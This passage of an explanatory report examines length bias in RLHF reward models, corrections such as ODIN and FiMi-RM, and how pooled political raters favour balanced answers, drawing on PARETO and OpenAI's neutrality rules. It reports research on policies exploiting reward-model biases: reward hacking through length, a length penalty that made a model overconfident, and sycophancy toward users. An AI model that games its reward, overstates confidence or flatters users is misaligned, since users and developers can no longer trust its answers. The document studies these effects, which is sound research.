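Even an ideal policy could write longer answers when long and short ones win equally often. Suppose all short answers score 0, while half the long ones score 1 and half score −1, so the data favour neither length. At β = 1, the exponential multiplies the probability of the good long answers by 2.72 and that of the bad ones by 0.37, for an average of 1.54, compared with 1 for short answers. The policy writes more long answers because the best answers are long. That extra length would be useful, so it wouldn't count as length bias.

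The evidence suggests that PPO would cause little unwanted growth if the reward model didn't favour length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the technical data, the growth stopped. Balancing didn't stop it on RLCD, but the reward model there still favoured length. GRPO's division by length could still make wrong answers longer, but overall length could rise or fall, and most of the measured changes are in reasoning.

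It is less certain whether DPO itself lengthens answers. Changing how it counts tokens removed between 30% and 80% of the growth in the length of Tulu2's answers, but the preferred answers in that experiment's data tended to be longer, so DPO's sum over tokens may only have magnified an existing preference for length. The length gaps between preferred and rejected answers in Park and colleagues' data were also large enough to explain a doubling of answer length at small values of β. Most of DPO's lengthening would probably disappear if preferred and rejected answers were exactly balanced in length, but none of these experiments measured how much would remain.

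## What happens when length is taken out of the reward

If a reward model's preference for length makes answers long, retraining the chat model without that preference should make them shorter. Their detail, caution and tone may change too, because these tend to vary with length.

### Three ways to remove length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

corrected reward = r − α · length

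In the earlier example, each extra token added 0.002 to the reward, and training at β = 0.1 lengthened answers from 200 tokens to 328. Setting α to 0.002 would cancel that growth, but setting it to 0.004 would shrink answers to 72 tokens. The right value is hard to find in practice, because the relation between reward and length changes as the policy's answers change, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN*.

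Their own method gives the reward model two outputs, q for quality and l for length, and uses the sum to predict raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q(A) + l(A) − q(B) − l(B))

On its own this separates nothing, since the model could divide the reward between the outputs in any way. So the researchers add a second penalty:

|correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length

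This is lowest when l follows length perfectly and q is unrelated to length. A third penalty discourages the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. After training the reward model, the developer discards l and trains the policy on q alone.

In the ODIN paper's test, an ordinary reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with length. ODIN's quality output reduced this to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, the published accuracies imply that the quality output still gave the longer answer a higher score in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, so it can be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher.

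Chen and colleagues then trained many policies and compared them at similar lengths, so that none could score higher just by writing more. At 210 tokens and above, GPT-4 rated the best ODIN policies higher than the best policies trained with the ordinary reward model. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers to those of models trained with a length penalty. ODIN's answers were therefore better for their length, but comparisons at equal length don't measure how much verbosity the method removes.

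Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that both methods assume a straight-line relation between length and reward. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network, f, to predict its scores from length alone. The reward model then trains further on a combined penalty:

−log P(the rater's choice) + |correlation of r with f(length)|

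Training alternates between the two models, eight steps each, so that f stays accurate as the reward model changes. The fitted curve rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed deduction per token large enough to correct short answers would therefore penalize long ones too heavily.

Zhao and colleagues compared the three corrections on two starting models. They relabeled 8,000 pairs of answers with each reward model, then used DPO to train a policy on the new labels. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, with AlpacaEval's correction for length.

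| Starting model and reward model | Accuracy, longer answer won | Accuracy, shorter answer won | Tokens after DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 267 | 57.4% |
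| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 250 | 57.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 214 | 58.0% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 189 | 59.5% |

FiMi-RM's answers were about 30% shorter than those from the ordinary reward model and won more often. The win rates of the other three methods differ too little to mean much without repeated runs.

Answers probably still grew somewhat longer with FiMi-RM. When the ordinary reward model picked the best of eight Qwen answers to each prompt, without any DPO training, its picks averaged 148 tokens. Because that reward model favours longer answers, the SFT model's typical answer was probably no longer than that. After DPO with FiMi-RM, answers averaged 174 tokens. The extra length could be useful content, bias that the correction missed, or an effect of DPO itself.

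*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter condition than zero correlation. It sorts answers into length ranges and penalizes any difference in score distribution between the ranges. The resulting policies did better than those from an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The technique also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. But Wang and colleagues tested the two corrections in separate experiments, so they didn't find out whether correcting for length affects sycophancy.

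### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked at what else changes when a penalty shortens answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model. From each score they subtracted a charge for length:

reward = r − λ · tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds. They measured answer length on ordinary chat prompts. To measure knowledge, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. In this experiment, the model also had to state how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be right.

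| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

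The heavier penalty made answers 17% shorter than they were after training without a penalty. It also widened the gap between confidence and free-form accuracy from 24 percentage points to 43. Training without a penalty left the gap about the same, so the penalty caused the change, not RLHF in general. Multiple-choice scores held steady, which suggests that the model hadn't simply lost knowledge.

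When a correction makes one trait less rewarding, training pushes harder on another that the reward model also favours. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Confidence is a plausible candidate for the second trait. Lamparth and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it stated higher confidence. A length penalty adds to the disadvantage that hedged answers already have, because hedging takes more words. For example, "It was probably 1912, though I'm not certain" uses more tokens than "1912".

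That could explain the extra confidence, but it's less clear why more of the answers were wrong. The researchers didn't measure refusals or test directly whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence.

The damage was clear only at λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original 192 tokens. At λ = 4, answers ended up close to their original length, which is nearer to what removing a bias should do. The small changes in accuracy and confidence there could be due to chance, although Lamparth and colleagues suspect that more runs would confirm them. Even at λ = 8, free-form accuracy had a wide margin of error, from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of harm, but not how often it does.

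A different correction had better results. Li and colleagues, whose ordinary GRPO run doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, also tried rescaling the reward within each group of answers. Average length barely changed, from 1,171 tokens to 1,178, while the model's score on the same difficult chat prompts rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Length grew early in training, then fell as the model dropped unnecessary text. However, this kind of chat score could rise even if the model had become overconfident.

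### Why a test on fixed answers can't reveal the problem

Developers commonly check a corrected reward model on a benchmark of existing answers, counting how often it scores the better of two answers higher. The policy then writes new answers. How a length penalty changes those depends on which other traits go with length in that policy's own writing. For a small correction, the formula from the earlier section gives:

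change in another trait ≈ −α · Cov(trait, length) / β

The covariance is taken over the reference model's answers. Suppose one model adds a hedge for every 200 extra tokens, and the length of its answers has a standard deviation of 80 tokens. With α at 0.002 and β at 0.1, the penalty removes about 128 tokens and 0.64 hedges from the average answer. If a second model hedges equally often in short and long answers, the same penalty does not change its hedging. A benchmark of fixed answers gives the same result in both cases, because neither model wrote those answers.

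By the same formula, the penalty makes a model's answers worse on average if its longer answers are usually better, and improves them if the longer answers are mostly padding. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the same corrected reward can lead to four different outcomes, depending on the starting model: a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a harmful shift to another bias, or a plain loss of quality. The benchmark results are identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

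The proof depends on the benchmark's answers coming from a different source than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them, a developer could reweight them to estimate what training would do. That estimate is unreliable when training favours answers the starting model rarely writes.

A correction can also change the size of the gaps between scores. This affects the policy in the same way as changing β, but a ranking test doesn't measure it.

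One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that this raised the average benchmark score of 33 reward models by about three points. Lamparth and colleagues tested the correction on five reward models, using each to pick from 64 answers per prompt. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy chooses between, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher. The chosen answers were slightly better for two reward models and slightly worse for two others.

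Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including many on length. For five of them, they found evidence of lower quality in at least one setting, though in two cases that evidence comes from their own re-tests. Twelve more, including ODIN and FiMi-RM, reported better answers but didn't measure enough other traits to rule out a shift to another bias. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting answers were. These methods may still work well, but the published evidence can't rule out that they replace one bias with another.

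ODIN did less well in the re-tests the survey describes than in the original tests. In one by Bu and colleagues, ODIN's answers won 28% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF answers and lost 31%, though they were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261. Another team's ODIN model did worse than the model it started from, so that attempt may simply have failed.

The paper proposes testing the correction on the answers it leads a policy to produce. The developer trains one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, or has each reward model choose among many sampled answers. The comparison should cover quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating it with at least two unrelated starting models and reporting the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions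 of the correction. If half strength works better, the full correction may have gone too far. If no strength helps, length probably did contain real information about quality.

In theory, these measurements can tell the four outcomes apart, but no one can measure true quality directly, and the tests cover only the traits someone thought to include. A developer who had checked only multiple-choice accuracy in the Llama experiment would have missed the damage.

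### Shorter answers and agreement

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking sycophancy partly because it varies with length. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, with a margin of error of about 16 characters. One possible reason is that telling people they behaved badly takes more explanation. The models also gave separate one-word verdicts on the same posts, and these had no reliable link to the length of the full answers.

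A penalty on length could therefore favour answers that flatter the user. The training experiment didn't show this, as there was no consistent trend in the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure. But the model already abandoned 65% of them before training, which left limited room for an increase. The experiment also measured giving in on facts, which is different from approving of someone's conduct.

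Removing a reward for length might also reduce flattery. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit a reward model's bias toward either long answers or flattery increased both. The effect of a length correction on sycophancy probably depends on the model and on what its longer answers contain.

### What developers do about length

Removing length from the reward isn't always desirable, because some questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues found that separating length from quality, as ODIN does, more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Their alternative keeps the length output but weights it according to the prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting answers won 37% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF answers and lost 28%, and they were 13% shorter.

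Developers can also ask for a suitable length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, notes that the system prompt for Claude 3 asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones. Models didn't always follow length instructions. The researchers gave each model a word limit equal to the shortest answer that three leading models had written to the same question. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37% and Llama 3 70B 10%.

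One solution was to add length limits to existing preference data. Suppose raters preferred a 300-word answer to a 100-word one. Adding a 200-word limit to the prompt makes the shorter answer the preferred one, while a limit that both answers meet leaves the raters' choice unchanged. Models trained on these pairs with DPO broke the limits less often, and the developer didn't have to choose one correct length. In August 2025, OpenAI gave programmers using GPT-5 a separate verbosity setting with low, medium and high values.

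Other developers reward brevity during training, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) lists the Chinese model Kimi 1.5 among those trained with a length penalty. Some other methods it lists penalize distance from a target length, or adjust the penalty to the question's difficulty.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* describes a more selective reward for easier problems. It gives a bonus to correct answers that are shorter than the average correct answer in their group. This made answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short, which removes one incentive to guess. But the method only works on questions with checkable answers.

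There is little public evidence on whether the chat models of 2026 write shorter answers overall. YapBench covers only models available at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 Instant comes from a single question.

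## Why pooling raters who disagree favours the balanced answer

If training combines all raters' ratings into one score, a balanced answer could get the highest score even when no rater likes it best. Suppose half of a developer's raters support a higher minimum wage and half oppose it. Each half would most like an answer that argues its own case and least like one that argues the other. Few raters would strongly dislike an answer that presents both cases, so its combined score could be higher than that of either one-sided answer.

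Whether pooling raters who disagree favours the balanced answer depends on how much their approval drops when an answer adds the other side's case to their own, and how much it drops when an answer gives only the other side's case.

### Approval of one-sided and balanced answers

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both amounts. They recruited 7,434 people in the United States and chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and a $15 minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some slanted towards one side. One question was how a $15 minimum wage benefits anyone.

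Each question received eight answers. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: an argument for each side and a balanced answer that combined the two. The balanced answer had a short opening, one paragraph of equal length for each side, in random order, and a closing paragraph that discussed the trade-offs without choosing a side. The researchers aimed for about 150 words in every answer and removed the formatting, so a preference for length or bullet points can't explain much of the result.

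Participants gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the answer, including "I approve of this AI response", from strongly disagree (0) to strongly agree (1). The table shows average approval in the resulting dataset, PARETO, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

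| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Evenly split pool | Beats the balanced answer when the pool is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 | over 78% conservative |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 | over 78% liberal |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 | – |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | over 73% liberal |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | over 80% liberal |
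| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.655 | never |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.645 | over 90% liberal |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 | never |

The "conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on that issue, whatever they call themselves. Most participants took the conservative position on some of their four issues and the liberal position on others.

Approval was 0.06 lower among people who read the balanced answer than among people who read their own side's argument, and 0.21 higher than among people who read the other side's argument. The gain is more than three times the loss, so in an evenly split pool the balanced answer has the highest average approval, even though neither side likes it best.

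If p is the liberal share of the pool, the liberal argument averages 0.47 + 0.28p and the balanced answer averages 0.68 + 0.01p, so the liberal argument scores higher once p exceeds about 0.78. GPT's default answer averages 0.60 + 0.12p and overtakes the balanced answer at a lower share, about 0.73, because conservatives rate it higher than an openly liberal argument. The published scores have only two decimal places, so these thresholds could be off by several percentage points.

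The balanced answer also drew the fewest strong objections. The researchers averaged each participant's ratings of an answer over the seven statements. Only 4% of those averages were 0.25 or lower for balanced answers, compared with 7% for the models' default answers and 14% for one-sided arguments. Balanced answers were also the most likely to be rated highly, with 42% of their averages at 0.75 or higher, compared with 34% for one-sided arguments.

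PARETO shows that people would favour balanced answers if they were well written. GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answers following detailed instructions, and the researchers didn't train any model on the ratings.

### A definition of neutrality based on approval

The study was designed to test a definition of political neutrality that *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls "maximum equal approval". Under this definition, a neutral answer meets two conditions. First, no other answer can raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Economists call the set of answers that meet this condition the Pareto frontier. Second, the neutral answer has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval of any answer in that set.

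Both conditions matter. Grok's default answers had almost equal approval from the two sides, but they were on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues, because some other answer nearly always had higher approval from both sides. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 issues and was the most neutral of the eight answers for 12 of them. No other answer was the most neutral for more than three issues.

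Ordinary preference training gives each rater's choice equal weight, while Stray's definition gives each side equal weight whatever its size. The two can favour the same answer, but they can differ when one side is much larger. In a pool that is 90% liberal, the liberal argument has an average approval of 0.72 and the balanced answer 0.69, so a developer who maximized average approval would train the model to take the liberal side, even though the balanced answer would still be the neutral one by Stray's definition.

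Ratings also depend on what raters are asked. In the 2025 proposal, people approved of an answer if they agreed that it fairly represented their view among others, which is easier than liking it. The later study's main results use general approval, but when participants judged fairness instead, they scored the balanced answer at most about two points lower on a 100-point scale than their own side's argument. A developer could therefore get more balanced answers from a model by asking the same raters to judge fairness or neutrality.

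### From approval to choices

The averages above depend on how much each rater approves of an answer, but RLHF usually records only which of two answers the rater chose. A slight preference therefore counts as much as a strong one.

Suppose raters always choose the answer they approve of more. Every liberal then picks the liberal argument over the balanced answer, and every conservative picks the balanced answer, so an evenly divided pool splits 50 to 50. The same happens when the balanced answer is compared with the conservative argument, and when the two one-sided arguments are compared with each other. All three answers get the same score, so the balanced answer no longer has an advantage. If 51% of the raters are liberal, the liberal argument wins.

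With these three answers, balance wins an even pool only if people's choices are somewhat noisy. A simple way to model this is:

P(a rater picks A over B) = sigmoid(k · (approval of A − approval of B))

The larger k is, the more reliably people pick the answer they approve of more. Suppose k = 5 and raters compare the balanced answer with the liberal argument. Conservatives approve of the balanced answer by 0.21 more, so they pick it 74% of the time. Liberals approve of it by 0.06 less, so they pick it 43% of the time. In a pool split evenly between the two groups, the balanced answer wins about 58% of these comparisons, because conservatives prefer it more strongly than liberals prefer the liberal argument and so choose more consistently.

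We can't determine k from PARETO, because no participant chose between two answers. The next table shows what would happen at several values of k.

| k | Conservatives pick balanced | Liberals pick balanced | Balanced wins in an even pool | Liberal share at which balanced stops winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 47% | 54% | 78% |
| 5 | 74% | 43% | 58% | 76% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% | 62% | 73% |
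| 20 | 99% | 23% | 61% | 64% |
| 50 | 100% | 5% | 52% | 52% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The advantage never exceeds about 63%, and it is small when choices are almost random or almost perfectly consistent. The noise can also come from careful raters who disagree with each other. If 43% of liberals consistently preferred the balanced answer and the rest consistently preferred the liberal argument, the pooled data would look the same as at k = 5.

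Real choices do seem noisy. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human rater rejected. The researchers attribute this partly to ambiguous pairs, and a second language model judging the answers also tended to disagree with the humans on those pairs. Most of these choices weren't about politics, however, and people may choose more consistently when an answer attacks something they believe.

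A 58% win rate is a mild preference, but training can amplify it just as it amplifies a mild preference for length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.34. If the reference model writes the three kinds of answer equally often, the ideal policy would write the balanced one 41% of the time at β = 1 and about 93% of the time at β = 0.1.

### How the rest of the answers affect the score

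A reward model learns from many answers, and each answer's score depends on how it does against all the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what the Bradley-Terry method does when the data leave out something that affects raters' choices, which they call hidden context. A rater's politics is an example, because the reward model is given the question and the answers but not who chose between them.

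They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

In a small example, a pool of raters split evenly between supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage compares five answers on the subject: a good argument for each side, a rant for each side, and a balanced answer. Their rankings contain no noise this time. Each side ranks its own good argument first, the balanced answer second, its own rant third, the other side's good argument fourth and the other side's rant last. An answer gets one point for each answer ranked below it.

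| Answer | Points from supporters | Points from opponents | Total | Average share of raters who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 6 | 75% |
| Good argument for | 4 | 1 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Good argument against | 1 | 4 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Rant for | 2 | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Rant against | 0 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

The balanced answer ranks first overall, even though raters choose it over each good argument only 50% of the time. This is because everyone prefers it to both rants, whereas opponents of a higher minimum wage prefer their own side's rant to a good argument for raising it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would predict that raters choose the balanced answer over either good argument 62% of the time.

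So the balanced answer can win even without noisy choices, as long as raters also see bad partisan answers. But if each side preferred even its own rant to the balanced answer, the balanced answer would get only 4 points and lose to both good arguments. The advantage also disappears if supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model not to rant, because raters then have no rants to reject.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified cases in which the scores rank answers by raters' average satisfaction. In one, people's opinions are spread equally widely around the average for every answer. Political answers don't meet that condition. In PARETO, the two sides were 0.28 apart on the liberal argument but only 0.01 apart on the balanced answer.

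Comparisons generally can't reveal average satisfaction, however many a developer collects, because they don't record how strongly people feel. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but hurts the poorer students a great deal. In the same way, a larger group of raters who mildly prefer to see the opposing political argument could outvote those who find it intolerable.

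Borda counts can also reward dishonest voting. In the example, the supporters could make their own good argument win by keeping their two answers on top but ranking the opponents' rant third, the balanced answer fourth and the opponents' good argument last. Their good argument would then get 5 points, and no other answer would get more than 4. Raters who see one pair at a time would find this hard to coordinate, but a single rater can still vote against every balanced answer.

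To address this, the researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. The range is narrow when raters broadly agree, while a wide range suggests that a hidden factor divides them. They tested the model on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With only one kind of judgment in the data, the answers themselves accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores, depending on the kind. With both kinds mixed together, that fell to 53%, so the method detected the disagreement without information about which kind of judgment each rater had made.

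A developer can then train on the low end of each range to avoid answers that some raters strongly dislike. In the same tests, this cut the share of cases in which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one from 25% to 13%. With political answers, it would probably favour balance more strongly than ordinary training does. The three PARETO answers would no longer tie even if the pool were evenly split and perfectly consistent, because only the balanced one avoids a low score from either side.

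### When people reject the balanced answer

The results in PARETO varied widely between issues. On abortion, the balanced answer scored 26 points lower among conservatives than the argument for their own side. In a pool split evenly between liberals and conservatives, it could average higher than that argument only if it gained more than 26 points among liberals, and the average gain across all issues was 21. On moving money from police departments to social services, the balanced answer scored 14 points lower among liberals than the argument for their own side.

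Both sides always had a paragraph of the same length, so Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people objecting to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Someone who sees an issue this way won't regard a balanced answer as a compromise and may think it almost as bad as the opposing argument. If so, their preference for the balanced answer over the other side's is no longer much stronger than their preference for their own side's answer over the balanced one.

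Few readers accused the balanced answers of false balance, meaning that the answers treated two positions as equally strong when they weren't. The researchers had a language model sort the comments of people who strongly disliked an answer. Of those who disliked a balanced one, 10% made this complaint, or about 15 of the roughly 3,700 people who read one, while 45% said the answer was one-sided. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

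Other participants liked answers that took a position. One liked Grok's default answer on gun control because it stated its position immediately. Among people who strongly liked a default answer, 20% praised it for taking a reasoned position.

On some questions, both sides may dislike a balanced answer. In 2025, Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and regenerated the reply until the model had given three different answers. One leaned towards yes, one leaned towards no, and one listed arguments for both. Stray expected the third to come closest to maximum equal approval, but suggested that perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of it. PARETO doesn't test this, because it covers disputes about policy and values and leaves out disputes about whether something happened.

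### What raters choose in existing preference data

If pooling favours balance in practice, the choices developers train on should show signs of it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for patterns without specifying them in advance. Their method represents the meaning of each answer in a pair as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network then breaks the difference into at most 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when the two answers are equally long.

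PRISM is the most relevant dataset. Its organizers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and the answers came from 21 models. The table gives changes in win rate in percentage points.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Neutral discussion of religion | +9 |
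| PRISM | Substantive information in reply to a question on abortion | +11 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Refusing to express an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Not presenting both sides' arguments | 0 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14 |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 |

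Movva and colleagues conclude that people in PRISM wanted the model to engage with the question in a balanced way. The evidence is stronger that they wanted engagement and a neutral tone than that they wanted both sides' arguments. Leaving out one side's arguments made no measurable difference to their preferences. An answer can avoid partisan language and still give only one side, so preferring a neutral tone isn't the same as preferring to see both sides.

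Controlling for length could hide part of a preference for balance. If answers that cover both sides are usually longer, the regression may attribute some of their success to length. The labels are also approximate. One PRISM feature, described as an impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions, raised the win rate by 5 points. Another, described as avoiding personal opinions and using an informational tone, lowered it by 8. The two features must differ in some way that the short descriptions miss.

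Outside PRISM, raters usually preferred a direct answer. The LMArena result is especially large, but it covers subjective requests of every kind, including many where caution is merely annoying. Someone who asks for a holiday recommendation, for example, has good reason to mark down a noncommittal answer. If a developer mixes several of these datasets, a reward model might learn to penalise hedging in general, including on political questions such as the minimum wage.

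The pooling argument predicts that balanced answers should win more often on divided political questions, even if no rater likes balance in itself. PRISM comes closest to testing this prediction, and only partly supports it. A better test would have liberals and conservatives choose between balanced and one-sided answers to the same question, and record each rater's politics.

### Who the raters are

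The calculations also depend on how evenly the raters are split. PARETO controlled this by aiming for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates when recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers filled the liberal and moderate places within a few days at $2.25 per person, then raised the pay to $3.00 to attract more conservatives. Their pilot studies had also drawn too many liberals. A developer who hires US raters online without such quotas may therefore get a pool that leans liberal.

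Community Alignment, another dataset that Movva and colleagues analysed, also leans left, with 75% of its raters describing themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Because that figure includes centrists, the liberal share could be well below the 73% at which GPT's default answer overtakes the balanced one in PARETO.

Raters' politics can also be a poor predictor of their choices. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment.

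It is harder to say who rates answers for commercial models. If OpenAI had drawn its 40 or so InstructGPT contractors at random from an evenly divided population, the chance of at least 30 being on a given side would be about one in a thousand. A lopsided group is much more likely to result from how a company recruits, for instance if it hires mostly graduates or people in one country.

The split also varies by issue. The same raters might divide evenly on gun control but nine to one on whether workers should be able to join a union. Stray and colleagues selected issues on which Americans are closely divided, and such issues favour a balanced answer. When nearly all the raters agree, pooling favours the answer they agree with, even if the wider public is split.

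A moderate lean among raters can tilt the model's answers slightly without making them one-sided. Suppose 65% of the pool is liberal. The balanced answer still has the highest average approval in PARETO, at 0.69, but GPT's default is close behind at 0.68. Under the earlier choice formula with k = 5, the balanced answer would beat GPT's default only 51% of the time and an openly liberal argument 54% of the time. Training on such a pool would therefore only weakly favour a strictly balanced answer over one that leans slightly left.

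## What developers' written rules say about neutrality and length

Pooling raters' choices modestly favours balanced answers, and only when the pool is split fairly evenly between liberals and conservatives. A written rule can have a larger effect. If a developer tells every rater to mark down answers that take sides, both groups should make the same choice, and their own politics matter less. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had such rules for years.

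### OpenAI's instructions to its reviewers

OpenAI's guidelines for the reviewers who rated ChatGPT's answers are dated July 2022, four months before the chatbot's launch. OpenAI published the part about political and controversial topics in February 2023, after users complained of political bias. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance. OpenAI also told reviewers in the guidelines not to favour any political group, and it called any bias that emerged anyway a bug.

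Under the published extract, if a user raised a controversial topic, the model was to offer to describe the views of different people and movements, without siding with any party. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the model was to write one without adding qualifications. The model was therefore to give balanced answers unless a user asked for one side. The Swedish researchers found much the same pattern in 2026, when all six of their models usually argued a side if the prompt asked for it.

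OpenAI gave reviewers a few broad categories instead of instructions for every question, discussed difficult cases with them in weekly meetings, and relied on the model to generalize from their ratings. Reviewers still had to use their own judgment, including about which topics were controversial. A reviewer who thought economists had settled the effects of a minimum wage might have preferred an answer that said so, while one who thought the minimum wage was a dispute about values would have wanted both sides.

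The date shows that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to give balanced answers before anyone outside the company had used it. It's unclear how much the instruction changed the answers, because OpenAI has never published a comparison with a model whose raters didn't have it.

### The Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its *Model Spec*, a much longer set of rules. The company planned to give it to researchers and raters as guidelines for creating RLHF data. It hadn't yet used the document in its published form, but had based parts of it on its existing RLHF instructions.

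Under the rule on objectivity, the model should have no personal opinions and no agenda to change the user's mind. It should describe the significant views on a topic and give the strongest reasoning for each. It should also explain how much support each view has and divide its attention accordingly rather than equally.

By October 2025 the rule treated factual and moral questions differently. OpenAI (2025) wanted evidence-based answers to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should clearly condemn slavery and genocide.

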